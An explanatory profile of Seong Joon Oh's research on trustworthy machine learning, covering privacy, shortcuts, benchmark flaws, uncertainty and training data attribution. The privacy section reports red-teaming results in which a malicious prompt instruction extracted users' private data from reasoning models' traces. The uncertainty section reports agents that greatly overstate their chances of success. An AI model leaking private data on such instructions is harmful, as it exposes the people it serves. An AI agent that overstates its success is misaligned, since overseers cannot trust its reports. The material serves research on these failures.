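# Seong Joon Oh on trustworthy machine learning and training data attribution

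## Who is Seong Joon Oh, and what does he mean by trustworthy machine learning?

Seong Joon Oh is a machine learning researcher and an associate professor at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea. He leads a research group, Scalable Trustworthy AI, which he started at the University of Tübingen in Germany in 2022 and moved to KAIST in 2026. The group studies how to make AI models reliable when conditions change, how to make them signal when they may be wrong, and how to explain their outputs. Part of the work on explanation concerns training data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples affected a model's output. If these methods worked well, a person harmed by an AI system might learn which data contributed to the harm. This possibility connects Oh's research to the question of how to hold AI developers accountable.

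According to the group's website, Oh studied mathematics at Cambridge, where he received a bachelor's degree in 2013 and a master's in 2014. He then did a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images, under Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. After finishing in 2018, he spent three and a half years as a research scientist at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER, and four years as a professor in Tübingen.

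### Privacy, in photographs and in reasoning text

Oh first worked on privacy. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics announced his thesis in August 2018 as *Image Manipulation against Learned Models*. In it, he asked whether software could identify people in photographs even when their faces were blurred, and how easily someone could find an input that would make a self-driving car leave the road.

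Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016) began with blurred faces in *Faceless Person Recognition*. They imagined a social media user who appears in many photographs, some tagged with their name. The software has to identify the user in an untagged photograph after the user has blurred their head or covered it with a black box. It uses what remains visible, mainly the body, the clothes and the scene. It also compares untagged photographs within an album, so a clear view of someone in one photograph can help identify them in another where their head is covered.

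The test set held about 600 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with roughly ten tagged pictures each. When the tagged and untagged pictures came from the same event, the software identified 86.4% of people correctly with all heads visible and 71.3% with every head covered. When the pictures came from different events, with different clothes and lighting, the figures were 51.1% and 23.9%. The last figure is twelve times what guessing would achieve. Oh and his co-authors concluded that a user gains more privacy by having no tagged pictures from an event than by blacking out every head in the pictures. They regarded their results as a lower bound on the loss of privacy, because the software did not use timestamps, locations or comments. It also relied on a 2012 image network that stronger ones have long since replaced.

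If covering a face protects so little, a user might try to interfere with the software directly. Researchers already knew that small, calculated changes to an image, nearly invisible to people, can make a recognition system fail. But the system's operator can respond, for instance by blurring the image slightly before analysing it, and the user does not know which response to expect. Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017), in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, treated this as a game between two players with opposite aims. Game theory gives the user a way to choose randomly among strategies that caps the recognition rate whichever response the operator picks. In their case study the cap was 7.3%, compared with a recognition rate of 87.8% for untouched photographs. The cap is guaranteed only if both sides use the same known recognition model and the user has listed every response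 open to the operator.

Oh has since returned to privacy, this time in language models. A reasoning model writes out intermediate text, its reasoning trace, before it answers, and developers often treat the trace as internal. In *Leaky Thoughts*, a paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP with Oh as last author, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to private data in the trace when the model serves as a personal assistant. They gave models invented user profiles and an errand such as booking a restaurant table, then asked for a particular item, such as the user's age, which is appropriate to share with a doctor but usually not with a restaurant. The prompt told the models to write placeholders in the trace instead of real values. Most of the eight reasoning models did so in about 1% of traces or fewer, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 5%. Real private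 data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model.

Longer reasoning made the models' answers more private but their reasoning traces less so. When Green and colleagues stretched the reasoning of three models to six times its length, the privacy score of the final answers rose by about 10 percentage points, while the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. Whether this matters depends on whether anyone can see the trace, and the evidence suggests they sometimes can. Models leaked some of their reasoning into the answer in about 5.6% of cases, and a simple malicious instruction in the prompt extracted additional private data about a quarter of the time. Removing the private data from the trace before the model answered raised privacy by about 3 points but lowered usefulness by about 8.

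Green and colleagues tested only open models, mostly with single questions rather than full assistant tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial products. But the same pattern appears in newer models. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends the test from users' own data to protected records about other people. Across four model families, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning alone, and telling the models not to repeat personal data there made no significant difference.

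### Beyond "what", towards "how"

The programme that Oh took to Tübingen starts from his argument that researchers have trained and judged models with too much attention to "what" (whether a model gets the task right) and too little to "how" (whether it gets there in the right way). He presented it in a talk for NAVER LABS Europe, *Scalable trustworthy AI* (2022), and again a few months later in a seminar at RIKEN-AIP, a Japanese research centre.

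Lecture notes from his Tübingen course, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), with Oh again as last author, illustrate the distinction with a model that learns to recognise trains. People usually photograph trains on rails, so a model that detects rails will give nearly the same answers on the training photographs as one that detects trains. Ordinary training doesn't push the model towards the right feature, because the label "train" rewards both equally. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone tests the model on an empty track. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature, like the rails, that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere.

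Oh concludes that the missing information has to come from people. At present it comes mostly from engineers, who adjust a model by trial and error until it behaves as they want. He would like more of it to come from the data. This conflicts with the usual benchmark competition, in which everyone trains on the same dataset and the best algorithm wins. He thinks such competitions reward increasingly complicated tricks that fit the benchmark and little else. He accepts that letting researchers bring new kinds of data makes fair comparison harder.

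In the talk, Oh called new ingredients the only way to make the "how" problem solvable. The lecture notes make a weaker claim, that labels alone are not guaranteed to contain the solution and probably do not. The weaker claim seems right. Labels cannot separate two features that always occur together, but real datasets contain exceptions, and how much a better algorithm can learn from those is an empirical question. Mucsányi and colleagues put the initial cost of a large dataset at anywhere from €10,000 to €10 million, so the proposal also depends on finding cheap guidance, which is sometimes possible. In one experiment they describe, a single photograph per category of the misleading background without the object (rails and no train) improved a measure of how well the model located objects by 2 percentage points. A hundred photographs per category improved it by 3.

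Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), including Oh, tried an even cheaper source in *Neglected Free Lunch*, a paper for the computer vision conference ICCV. ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, was labelled by online workers who looked at grids of pictures and clicked on those that showed, say, a border collie. The collection's creators kept the labels but threw away the records of where each worker clicked, how the mouse moved and how long the choice took. Han and colleagues call these traces annotation byproducts. They suspected that people tend to click on the object rather than the grass behind it, so a click gives a rough hint about where to look.

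Since nobody had kept the original traces, Han and colleagues ran the labelling again for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures and recorded the new traces. Workers re-selected 86.7% of the pictures. Where ImageNet also supplied a box around the object, the click fell inside the box 82.9% of the time. The team then trained image classifiers to both name the object and predict the position of the click. They dropped the second task after training, so the finished model needs no clicks to run.

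The gains were mostly small. The largest model tested, a vision transformer, went from 81.6% to 82.5% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, while a common mid-sized network went from 77.4% to 77.5%. The more telling test used pictures that combine objects and backgrounds from different photographs, because a model that relies on backgrounds should do badly on them. The large model improved from 18.1% to 23.9%, though two of the seven models lost about 2 points. Han and colleagues also trained models to predict random points, to check whether any second task would have helped. Some of the benefit did come from simply having a second task. In one set of runs, random points raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.2%, and real clicks raised it to 73.0%.

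The traces are free, as the title says, for anyone who saves them while building a new dataset. Repeating the work for ImageNet cost $24,000, with one worker per picture instead of the original ten, and more workers might have given stronger results. A click also gives only limited information about "how", because it indicates where to look but not what to conclude. Mouse movements can also disclose things about the workers, which raises the privacy concern Oh studied in his doctorate. Han and colleagues ask data collectors to obtain consent where appropriate and not to exploit private information.

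### The last barrier

Oh gives a practical reason for this work. In *Deploying General AI in the Private World*, an online talk for the heidelberg.ai seminar series in August 2025, he argued that general-purpose AI was not yet ready to deliver a large jump in productivity, despite its breakthroughs in mathematics and coding. He named three obstacles. People struggle to encode the nuances of what they want. Developers struggle to manage the feedback they need to correct and debug a system. Organisations need assurance about privacy, legal compliance and trustworthiness.

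Oh goes further on his personal page, where he describes trustworthiness as "the last barrier to the AI productivity revolution". He states this as a belief and offers no measurement to support it. The home page of his group, Scalable Trustworthy AI, lists the problems he has in mind: models invent facts, leak private information, cannot easily learn new things or forget old ones, and need prohibitive amounts of computing to train and personalise. The last problem concerns efficiency more than trust, so he is using "trustworthiness" broadly. The group proposes keeping facts in editable stores outside the model and leaving the reasoning inside, which is meant to help with several of these problems. "Scalable" means that the group prefers solutions many people can use on large systems to elaborate methods that succeed only on small test problems.

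### The basic terms

The lecture notes *Trustworthy Machine Learning* cover how models perform on unfamiliar data, how to explain them, how to estimate their uncertainty, and how to evaluate all of this. Their scope is narrower than the title might suggest, since they leave out fairness, privacy and security, misuse, environmental cost and governance, which Mucsányi and colleagues also name as core parts of the field.

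Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs that differ systematically from the training data. For a model trained on daytime street scenes, night scenes are OOD, and the model will usually do worse on them. An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely a model is to be wrong or how ambiguous the input is. A self-driving car could use one to recognise an unusual road and prompt the driver to take over.

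Training data attribution falls under explanation. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, but those numbers come from training examples that people can read. Attribution can also help developers fix errors. If they trace an error to wrongly labelled pictures, they can relabel them, remove them or add better ones. The aim is to find out how the model would have behaved without a given example. The direct method is to remove the example, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take far too much computing, so researchers look for ways to estimate the effect.

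Training randomness complicates even the direct comparison. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. If a developer removes one example, retrains and sees a different output, the difference may be due to the removal or to chance.

Accountability, finally, means that affected people, auditors or courts can establish why a system acted as it did and who must answer for it. Attribution addresses only one part of the "why", the contribution of the data. Who must answer is a question of law and institutions, which is part of the governance that the lecture notes set aside.

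## What has his work shown about when models fail and whether they know it?

Oh's distinction between "what" and "how" implies that a badly trained model can still score well on a test. He and his co-authors have examined this mostly in image models, by checking whether published scores were sound and by identifying which features the models had learned. He has also studied whether a model can signal that it is about to fail.

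### Progress that came from the test

To train a model to locate objects in photographs, researchers usually need people to draw a box around each object, which costs far more than naming it. Weakly supervised object localisation tries to avoid that cost by teaching the model to locate objects using only category names, such as "duck", as labels. A standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), produces a heat map of the areas that contributed most to a trained classifier's answer, then draws a box around everything above a chosen threshold. CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the duck's head, so many later methods hid parts of the picture during training to make the model use the rest. Published scores rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

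Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that almost all of this progress disappeared when the methods were compared fairly. Each method has settings, such as the threshold or the amount of the picture to hide. Researchers had chosen these by checking results on pictures whose correct boxes they knew, in several cases the test pictures themselves. This leaked information about location, which the task is supposed to withhold. Some papers also used one fixed threshold for every method, which favoured methods with more spread-out heat maps even when the best box they could produce was no better.

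Choe and colleagues argued that category names alone cannot solve the task. Suppose water is a stronger sign of a duck picture than duck feet are. A model that scores each patch by how strongly it indicates "duck" will score the water above the feet, so no threshold can include the feet without the water. They proved that a correct threshold exists only if every part of the object indicates the category at least as strongly as every part of the background. The proof covers methods that score patches this way, as CAM does. It might not apply to a method with further assumptions, say about the shapes of objects, but those assumptions would also be information beyond category names.

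They therefore gave every method the same small set of pictures with known object locations, separate from the test set, and tried 30 random combinations of settings for each. They compared CAM with five later methods on three networks and three datasets, using each method's best threshold. CAM averaged 63.8%. The best later method beat it by 0.2 points, and the worst fell 1.1 points below it. Two of the later methods were partly their own work. Choe and a co-author had developed the method behind the published records, which scored 0.1 points below CAM. Oh had helped develop CutMix, which scored 0.1 points above. CutMix pastes a patch of one training picture into another and mixes their labels accordingly. It is mainly meant to improve classification, and this result does not count against it for that purpose.

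The few known locations were more useful for training than for tuning. A simple model trained directly on them, with 5 to 10 pictures per category, averaged 75.7%. The gap was widest on the bird photographs, where the model scored 92.0%, compared with 70.8% for the best weakly supervised results, probably because every object there is a bird, so the 200 categories are effectively one. On ImageNet the scores were closer, at 66.3% and 63.8%.

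Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that performance still dropped significantly when they chose models without using any hand-drawn boxes. They proposed using software-generated boxes instead, which gave results comparable to hand-drawn ones.

Oh also helped correct benchmarks with faulty answer keys. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects but carry one label, and ReLabel (2021) used a stronger model to supply labels for each region. ECCV Caption (2022) added missing answers to a test in which models match photographs to captions. The original key accepted only the captions people had written for each photograph, so a model was marked wrong for choosing another that fitted equally well. Both machines and people checked the added matches.

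### Which shortcut a network takes

A model that identifies ducks by detecting water is using a shortcut. In real data it is hard to say why a model uses one shortcut rather than another, because some features predict the label better than others. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) removed that difference by building training sets of drawn shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so a network could classify every image correctly from any one of them.

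The test pictures then mixed features from different categories. For example, suppose category 1 contains small red squares, category 2 medium green triangles and category 3 large blue ellipses. If the network sees a small blue triangle, an answer of 1 means it uses size, 2 means shape and 3 means colour.

The team trained three quite different kinds of network, ten times each, and the networks' answers followed colour nearly 100% of the time. In two of the three kinds, the answers agreed with the other features 33.3% of the time, the rate expected by chance with three categories. The third kind, a convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. When the team left colour out, size became the dominant feature. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the networks leaned towards ethnicity, then gender, then age. This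 preference was weaker than the one for colour, and the three features together did not fully account for the networks' answers, so some unlabelled feature probably played a part.

Scimeca and colleagues looked for an explanation in the space of possible solutions. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a very large space, and many points fit the training data perfectly. Some of these solutions use colour and others use orientation. None can be both kinds, because the two kinds give different answers on the test pictures. If colour solutions take up much more of the space, training will usually end at one of them.

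To compare the sizes of these regions, the team first trained networks to use one chosen feature by showing them pictures where only that feature predicted the label. They then disturbed the weights by increasing amounts and trained the networks again. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that used shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour. The team also traced a path of near-perfect solutions from a colour network to an orientation network. Colour remained the dominant feature until close to the orientation end.

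Solutions that rely on colour may be common because colour is simple. Earlier theory holds that randomly chosen weights produce a function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants. Simple functions should therefore be exponentially more common. Nobody can compute K in general, so Scimeca and colleagues instead measured the size of the smallest network that could learn each feature. The smallest network had about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. This order closely matches the order in which networks prefer the features.

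This is suggestive but not conclusive. Four features in one family of networks are a small sample, and the bound applies to random weights, not trained ones. The estimates also cover only the drawn shapes, not the faces, so calling ethnicity a "simple" feature is an extrapolation. Whether or not the explanation is right, a network may adopt a sensitive characteristic because it is the easiest feature to learn, even when a more acceptable one would work equally well on the training data.

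### When a better score means a worse model

Shortcuts would matter less if developers could detect them from ordinary test scores. Several large studies had suggested something close to this. Across many models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on OOD data tended to rise together, and some researchers advised developers to concentrate on the familiar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that this advice can fail. ("ID" stands for in-distribution, meaning test data of the same kind as the training data.)

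Teney and colleagues' main case was Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue in which a model must detect tumours. The OOD images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data and with ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 models. Another 24,000 came from a method that trains 24 copies at once and penalises them for being sensitive to the same features.

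Among models built on the same network, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy at the new hospital often rose together up to a point. Beyond that point, models that did better on familiar images did worse at the new hospital. When this happens, a developer who keeps the model with the highest accuracy on familiar images will discard models that would have worked better at the new hospital.

Earlier studies could miss this because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of ordinary training and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar accuracy on familiar images and widely varying accuracy on new ones, as a previous study had reported. Some researchers make the problem worse by discarding every model with less than optimal accuracy on familiar images before they look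 at OOD results, so they cannot find out if a discarded model did better on OOD data.

The team found a trade-off between the two accuracies in four of five further datasets, though its strength varied. It was clear when models sorted abstracts of scientific papers from a later period, and for pictures of birds whose typical backgrounds the dataset's creators had deliberately swapped. For online comments, it depended on how much of the network the team retrained. For yearbook portraits, it was small and appeared only among the most accurate models. In the fifth dataset, which involved predicting hospital readmission, the two accuracies mostly rose together.

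A simple linear model shows how the conflict arises. Some of its inputs have a stable relationship with the answer. Others are copies of the answer with added noise, and the amount of noise changes between familiar and new data. Teney and colleagues proved that adding another noisy copy always reduces the error on familiar data, but increases the error on new data if the noise changes enough.

These results show that trade-offs occur but not how often, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. The trade-off is not a fixed limit, because other methods that build in knowledge of the task had already exceeded Teney and colleagues' best results on Camelyon17 in both conditions. They recommend tracking several measures, including performance on more than one kind of data. That requires some data from outside the familiar conditions, which a developer may not have before deployment. Later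 work by other groups supports the warning. Naganuma and colleagues tried a wider range of training settings and found more varied relationships than the steady upward trend.

A single model may settle on the wrong feature, so a developer could train several that use different ones. Oh and his co-authors pursued this idea in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), where they encouraged the networks in a group to disagree on difficult training examples.

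### More data, or more varied data?

Teney and colleagues doubted that more data alone would remove these conflicts, since a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested a related question, whether a model that has seen red squares and blue circles can recognise a blue square. This matters because even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, most pairings of nouns and adjectives, such as "melted apple", rarely or never occur.

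Uselis and colleagues controlled how many values each feature could take and how many combinations of values the model saw during training. With three values per feature and each value appearing in two combinations, the model saw six of the nine possible pairs. Its accuracy was near 100% on those six, but for some features it fell sharply on the other three. The drop was about 78 points for recognising handwritten digits in colours the model hadn't seen them in. Training on four times as many pictures barely helped, and drops of 60 to 80 points remained.

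However, that comparison put scale at a disadvantage, because the models saw only one combination per value. Each colour always came with the same shape, as in the training sets of Scimeca and colleagues, so the model could not have learned to tell colour from shape however many extra pictures it saw. The experiments that varied how many combinations the models saw are better evidence. When models saw 25% to 75% of the possible combinations, they recognised unseen ones 60% to 80% of the time. Above 75%, accuracy passed 90% on most of the datasets.

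The models that did well also represented pictures differently. A network represents each picture as a vector, a long list of numbers. In the successful models, the vector for "blue square" was close to the sum of one vector for "blue" and another for "square". This structure makes new combinations easy to infer. For example, subtracting the vector for a red circle from the one for a red square and adding the one for a blue circle gives approximately the vector for a blue square, because the red and circle parts cancel. Uselis and colleagues proved that, if the structure is exact and the feature vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the rest correctly. But their own models acquired the structure only after seeing most of the combinations, so the proof does not offer a way to train a model from scratch on only a few.

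Widely used image models had part of this structure. CLIP was best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, and for some features the best model classified more than 90% of new combinations correctly, but no model did so for every feature. The models date from 2023 or earlier and the pictures were simple, so the figures may not describe current systems. However, the tests favoured the models, because the team looked at only two features at a time and, for each model, reported the version that did best on the test set. Choe and colleagues had objected to that practice when it makes a new method look better than it is, but here it makes the failures more convincing.

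### Can a model tell that it is failing?

Oh has worked on uncertainty estimates since *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (2019), which represents an image as a spread of possible positions instead of a single point. The more ambiguous the image, the wider the spread. PCME (2021) does the same for matching images and captions, since one caption may fit many photographs. The URL benchmark (2023) tests whether uncertainty estimates remain useful on datasets the model wasn't trained on, and *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) provides general-purpose image models that come with uncertainty estimates.

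Many researchers want an uncertainty estimate to indicate the source of the uncertainty as well as its size. They call the uncertainty aleatoric when, for example, a photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify the animal in it, in which case a better photograph helps. They call it epistemic when the animal is clear but absent from the training data, in which case more training data helps. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether existing methods can distinguish the two.

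The usual approach collects several predictions for the same image, for example from networks with different random starting points. If each network gives a cat and a dog equal chances, the image is probably ambiguous. If one is sure of a cat and another is sure of a dog, they probably lack knowledge. A standard formula expresses this:

H(y|x) = E[H(y|π,x)] + I(y;π|x)

Here x is the image, y is the label and π is the probabilities that one network assigns. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, which should capture ambiguity. The second term is the disagreement between those predictions, which should capture ignorance.

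In practice the two terms measured nearly the same thing. Mucsányi and his co-authors reimplemented 19 methods. The formula applies to the 12 that produce a range of predictions. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two terms was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12, where 1 means both rank the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. But the team estimated this part at 0.45 or less, using a second formula that failed in the same way.

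They did find one pair of estimates, an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a measure of how far an image lies from the training data, with a correlation of only 0.15. This suggests that separation is possible, but the team had tuned the distance measure on the same kind and strength of image corruption that they used to test for unfamiliar inputs. Its lead vanished when they made the corruption one step stronger. No method measured ambiguity well. When the team compared the estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, almost all correlations fell between 0.37 and 0.46.

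The results were better for the simpler question of whether an answer is likely to be wrong. Most methods did about as well as an ordinary network's own confidence, which was already good. On ImageNet, the estimates separated right from wrong answers almost as well after the team added blur, noise and other corruptions, even at the strongest level, where accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures, the estimates got worse as accuracy fell. The ranking of methods also differed substantially between the two datasets on nine of 13 tasks, so the best method on a small benchmark may not be the best on a large one.

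This is encouraging for a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person. However, the benchmark tested blur and noise, not shortcuts that stop working. A network that recognises trains by their rails would probably be just as confident when shown an empty track. The benchmark also covered only image classification with fully trained models. De Jong and colleagues (2024) followed it up with smaller training sets, where ignorance should matter more.

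APRICOT (2024), which Oh co-authored, trains a second, smaller model to estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be correct, using only the text of the question and answer. It therefore works on black-box models, whose weights and training data outsiders cannot see.

The field is now turning to agents, which take many steps and use tools, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. In July 2026 Oh was an invited speaker at *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), an ICML workshop in Seoul on how agents should report uncertainty and when they should stop. The programme lists his talk without a title or abstract. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey by a different researcher, Changdae Oh, notes that most work still concerns single questions.

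Early results for agents are less reassuring than those for image classifiers. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the agents had less information. Estimates were best calibrated when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs.

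## How reliable is training data attribution for a single prediction?

Training data attribution aims to identify the training examples behind a model's error, whereas an uncertainty estimate can only indicate that an answer may be wrong. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (NeurIPS 2023), Nguyen, Seo and Oh argued that the effect of a single training example is often smaller than the chance differences between training runs. They concluded that people should trust attribution only for the rare pairs of training and test examples where the effect stands out from those differences.

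### The score and its approximation

Suppose a network misclassifies a test image z, and a developer suspects that the training image zⱼ is responsible. The usual score compares the network's loss on z, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, after training without zⱼ and with it:

τ(zⱼ, z) = L(z; θ₋ⱼ) − L(z; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights after training on the full dataset, and θ₋ⱼ for the weights after training on everything except zⱼ. A positive score means the network does worse without the image, so the image helped, and a negative score means the image hurt. This method is called leave-one-out retraining, and researchers usually treat it as the ground truth when they test methods that need less computation.

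The best-known cheaper method, the influence function, needs only the finished network:

τ(zⱼ, z) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(z; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zⱼ; θ)

N is the number of training examples. Each ∇L is a gradient, which lists how the loss on one image would change if each weight moved slightly. If the gradients of the two images point the same way, a training step that reduces the loss on zⱼ also reduces it on z. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse accounts for the weights moving easily in some directions and hardly at all in others. (Nguyen and colleagues write the formula with a minus sign and without 1/N, which gives the effect of giving zⱼ more weight in training instead of removing it.) Simpler methods leave out H. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the two gradients, and Grad-Cos also divides by their lengths, so only their directions count.

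### Why one score is not enough

Training randomness affects both terms of the score, so Nguyen and colleagues treat a trained network as one draw from a distribution of networks that the same dataset could have produced. They call this view Bayesian, after the branch of statistics that describes a model by a distribution over its possible weights. The score has a mean and a spread across those networks.

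In an invented example of why the spread matters, a developer trains a network four times on the full dataset, four times without image A and four times without image B, and records the loss on one test image after each run.

| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| Without image A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.485 |
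| Without image B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.940 |

Pairing each run on the full dataset with each run without image A gives 16 scores, with a mean effect of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. A developer who trained only once each way could get a score as high as 0.20 or as low as −0.16, and might conclude that the image was helpful or harmful. Only the attribution to image B can be trusted, because its mean effect is 0.465 and its lowest score is 0.30, with a standard deviation that is also about 0.11.

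### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues chose datasets small enough that they could retrain without each image in turn. One had 150 handwritten digits of three kinds from MNIST, and the other had 500 pictures from CIFAR-10. They trained ten times on the full dataset and ten times on each version with one image missing, and kept five checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the end of each run. This gave 50 networks per version. With 900 test digits and 500 test pictures, they could score 135,000 pairs of training and test images on MNIST and 250,000 on CIFAR-10.

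For each pair, they used a t-test to compare the mean effect with its spread. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a mean effect at least this large if the true effect were zero. Researchers conventionally count a p-value below 0.05 as significant. These are the averages over all pairs for true retraining:

| Network | Images | What varied between runs | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
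| Two-layer convolutional | MNIST | Starting weights | 0.331 |
| Two-layer convolutional | MNIST | Order of the data | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.692 |
| Vision transformer | MNIST | Order of the data | 0.786 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | Order of the data | 0.777 |

For the small network on MNIST, the starting weights caused much more noise than the order of the data. The same was true on CIFAR-10, though the size of the difference is unclear because the paper gives two values for varied data order, 0.487 and 0.623.

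Nguyen and colleagues attribute the jump from 0.025 to 0.786 to the greater complexity of the vision transformer. That is plausible, but the transformer had also already been trained on other images, and the team adjusted only a small set of added weights. The evidence from adding a third layer to the convolutional network is weaker than it looks. In the paper's full list of experiments, the team lists those runs as varying the starting weights, and the matching figures are 0.331 for two layers and 0.370 for three on MNIST, and 0.692 and 0.687 on CIFAR-10.

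Every experiment with a convolutional network produced some low-noise pairs, but those with the vision transformer produced practically none.

### Why the estimates did not match retraining

Retraining takes too much computation for routine use, so it matters a lot whether estimates that need less computation agree with it. No method's mean score correlated with the mean effect of retraining. The estimates did correlate with the effect of taking one additional training step on the image in question.

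Nguyen and colleagues explain this as the difference between a local change and a global one. An extra training step moves the finished weights slightly, and the gradient methods also describe small changes around those weights. Retraining without an image removes its contribution from every stage of training, so the network may arrive at quite different weights.

Grad-Cos scores on MNIST were also far more stable than the effects they were supposed to estimate, with a mean p-value of 0.003 compared with 0.331 for retraining. A developer who checked only whether the scores were repeatable would be falsely reassured.

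The advice to use only low-noise pairs is sound but hard to follow, because identifying them requires retraining many times, which the estimates were supposed to avoid. Apart from Grad-Cos, the methods' scores tended to vary most for the pairs where the effect of retraining also varied most, which might help developers screen out noisy pairs with little computation. But the p-values agreed poorly, so a pair that looks stable under an influence function may be unstable under retraining. The estimates correlated better with retraining among the low-noise pairs, but still only weakly.

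### How far the statistics go

The datasets were tiny, and the convolutional networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures classified fewer than 40% of the test pictures correctly. A single example should matter even less in a large dataset. When the team trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits and checked 1,000 pairs, the mean p-value was 0.761. But the mean did not rise steadily with dataset size. It was 0.058 with 30 digits, 0.714 with 90 and 0.331 with 150.

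The t-test is a more serious weakness. As printed, its formula treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 networks with 50 others as independent measurements, but they come from only 100 networks, which come from 20 training runs. Even if all 100 networks were independent, the formula would understate the uncertainty of the mean about sevenfold, which should make the p-values too low.

Yet many of the average p-values look too high. If no image had any effect, a valid test would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging about 0.5, so a lack of effect can't easily explain averages of 0.692 and 0.786. A likely reason is that the runs with and without an image shared their starting weights and data order. Two matched runs may end up with similar losses, which keeps the mean difference small. But nine in ten pairings compare networks from unmatched runs, and those differences inflate the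 spread. The p-values are therefore more useful for rough comparisons between settings than as literal probabilities.

The mean of 0.331 also doesn't show how many pairs are usable. It could come from a majority of clear effects and a minority of pure noise, or from 135,000 equally doubtful pairs. With that many pairs, a valid test at the 0.05 threshold would pass about 6,750 even if no image had any effect, so anyone who relies on a low-noise pair should confirm it with new training runs.

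The main point still holds, and the invented example illustrates it without any test. At the spread in that example, a developer could establish that image A has a mean effect of 0.01 with roughly 500 runs that include the image and 500 that don't. The result would be statistically significant but would explain almost nothing about the loss of any one network.

### One model or many possible models?

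An auditor who investigates a harmful answer usually has one model in mind. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat that model as fixed, but they point out that the model trained without the example would still be uncertain. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models develop during training, distinguishes two kinds of attribution method. Some estimate what would happen if a developer reshuffled the data and trained again, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that particular model. The results can differ, partly because examples that come later in training have more influence.

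In the invented example, suppose the deployed model is run 4 on the full dataset, and run 4 without image A used the same starting weights and data order. Removing the image then reduces the loss from 0.60 to 0.44. In that sense image A did harm this model's answer, even though it has no consistent effect across runs. But almost any small disturbance might have changed the course of training. An auditor would also need to test removing other images from the same run to see whether image A's effect was unusual.

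Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also start from a single trained model. They disturb its weights many times and record the losses on the training and test examples. If the two losses rise and fall together, the training example probably helps with the test example. The score is the negative of their covariance, a measure of how closely they move together:

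BIF(zⱼ, z) = −Cov(L(zⱼ; w), L(z; w))

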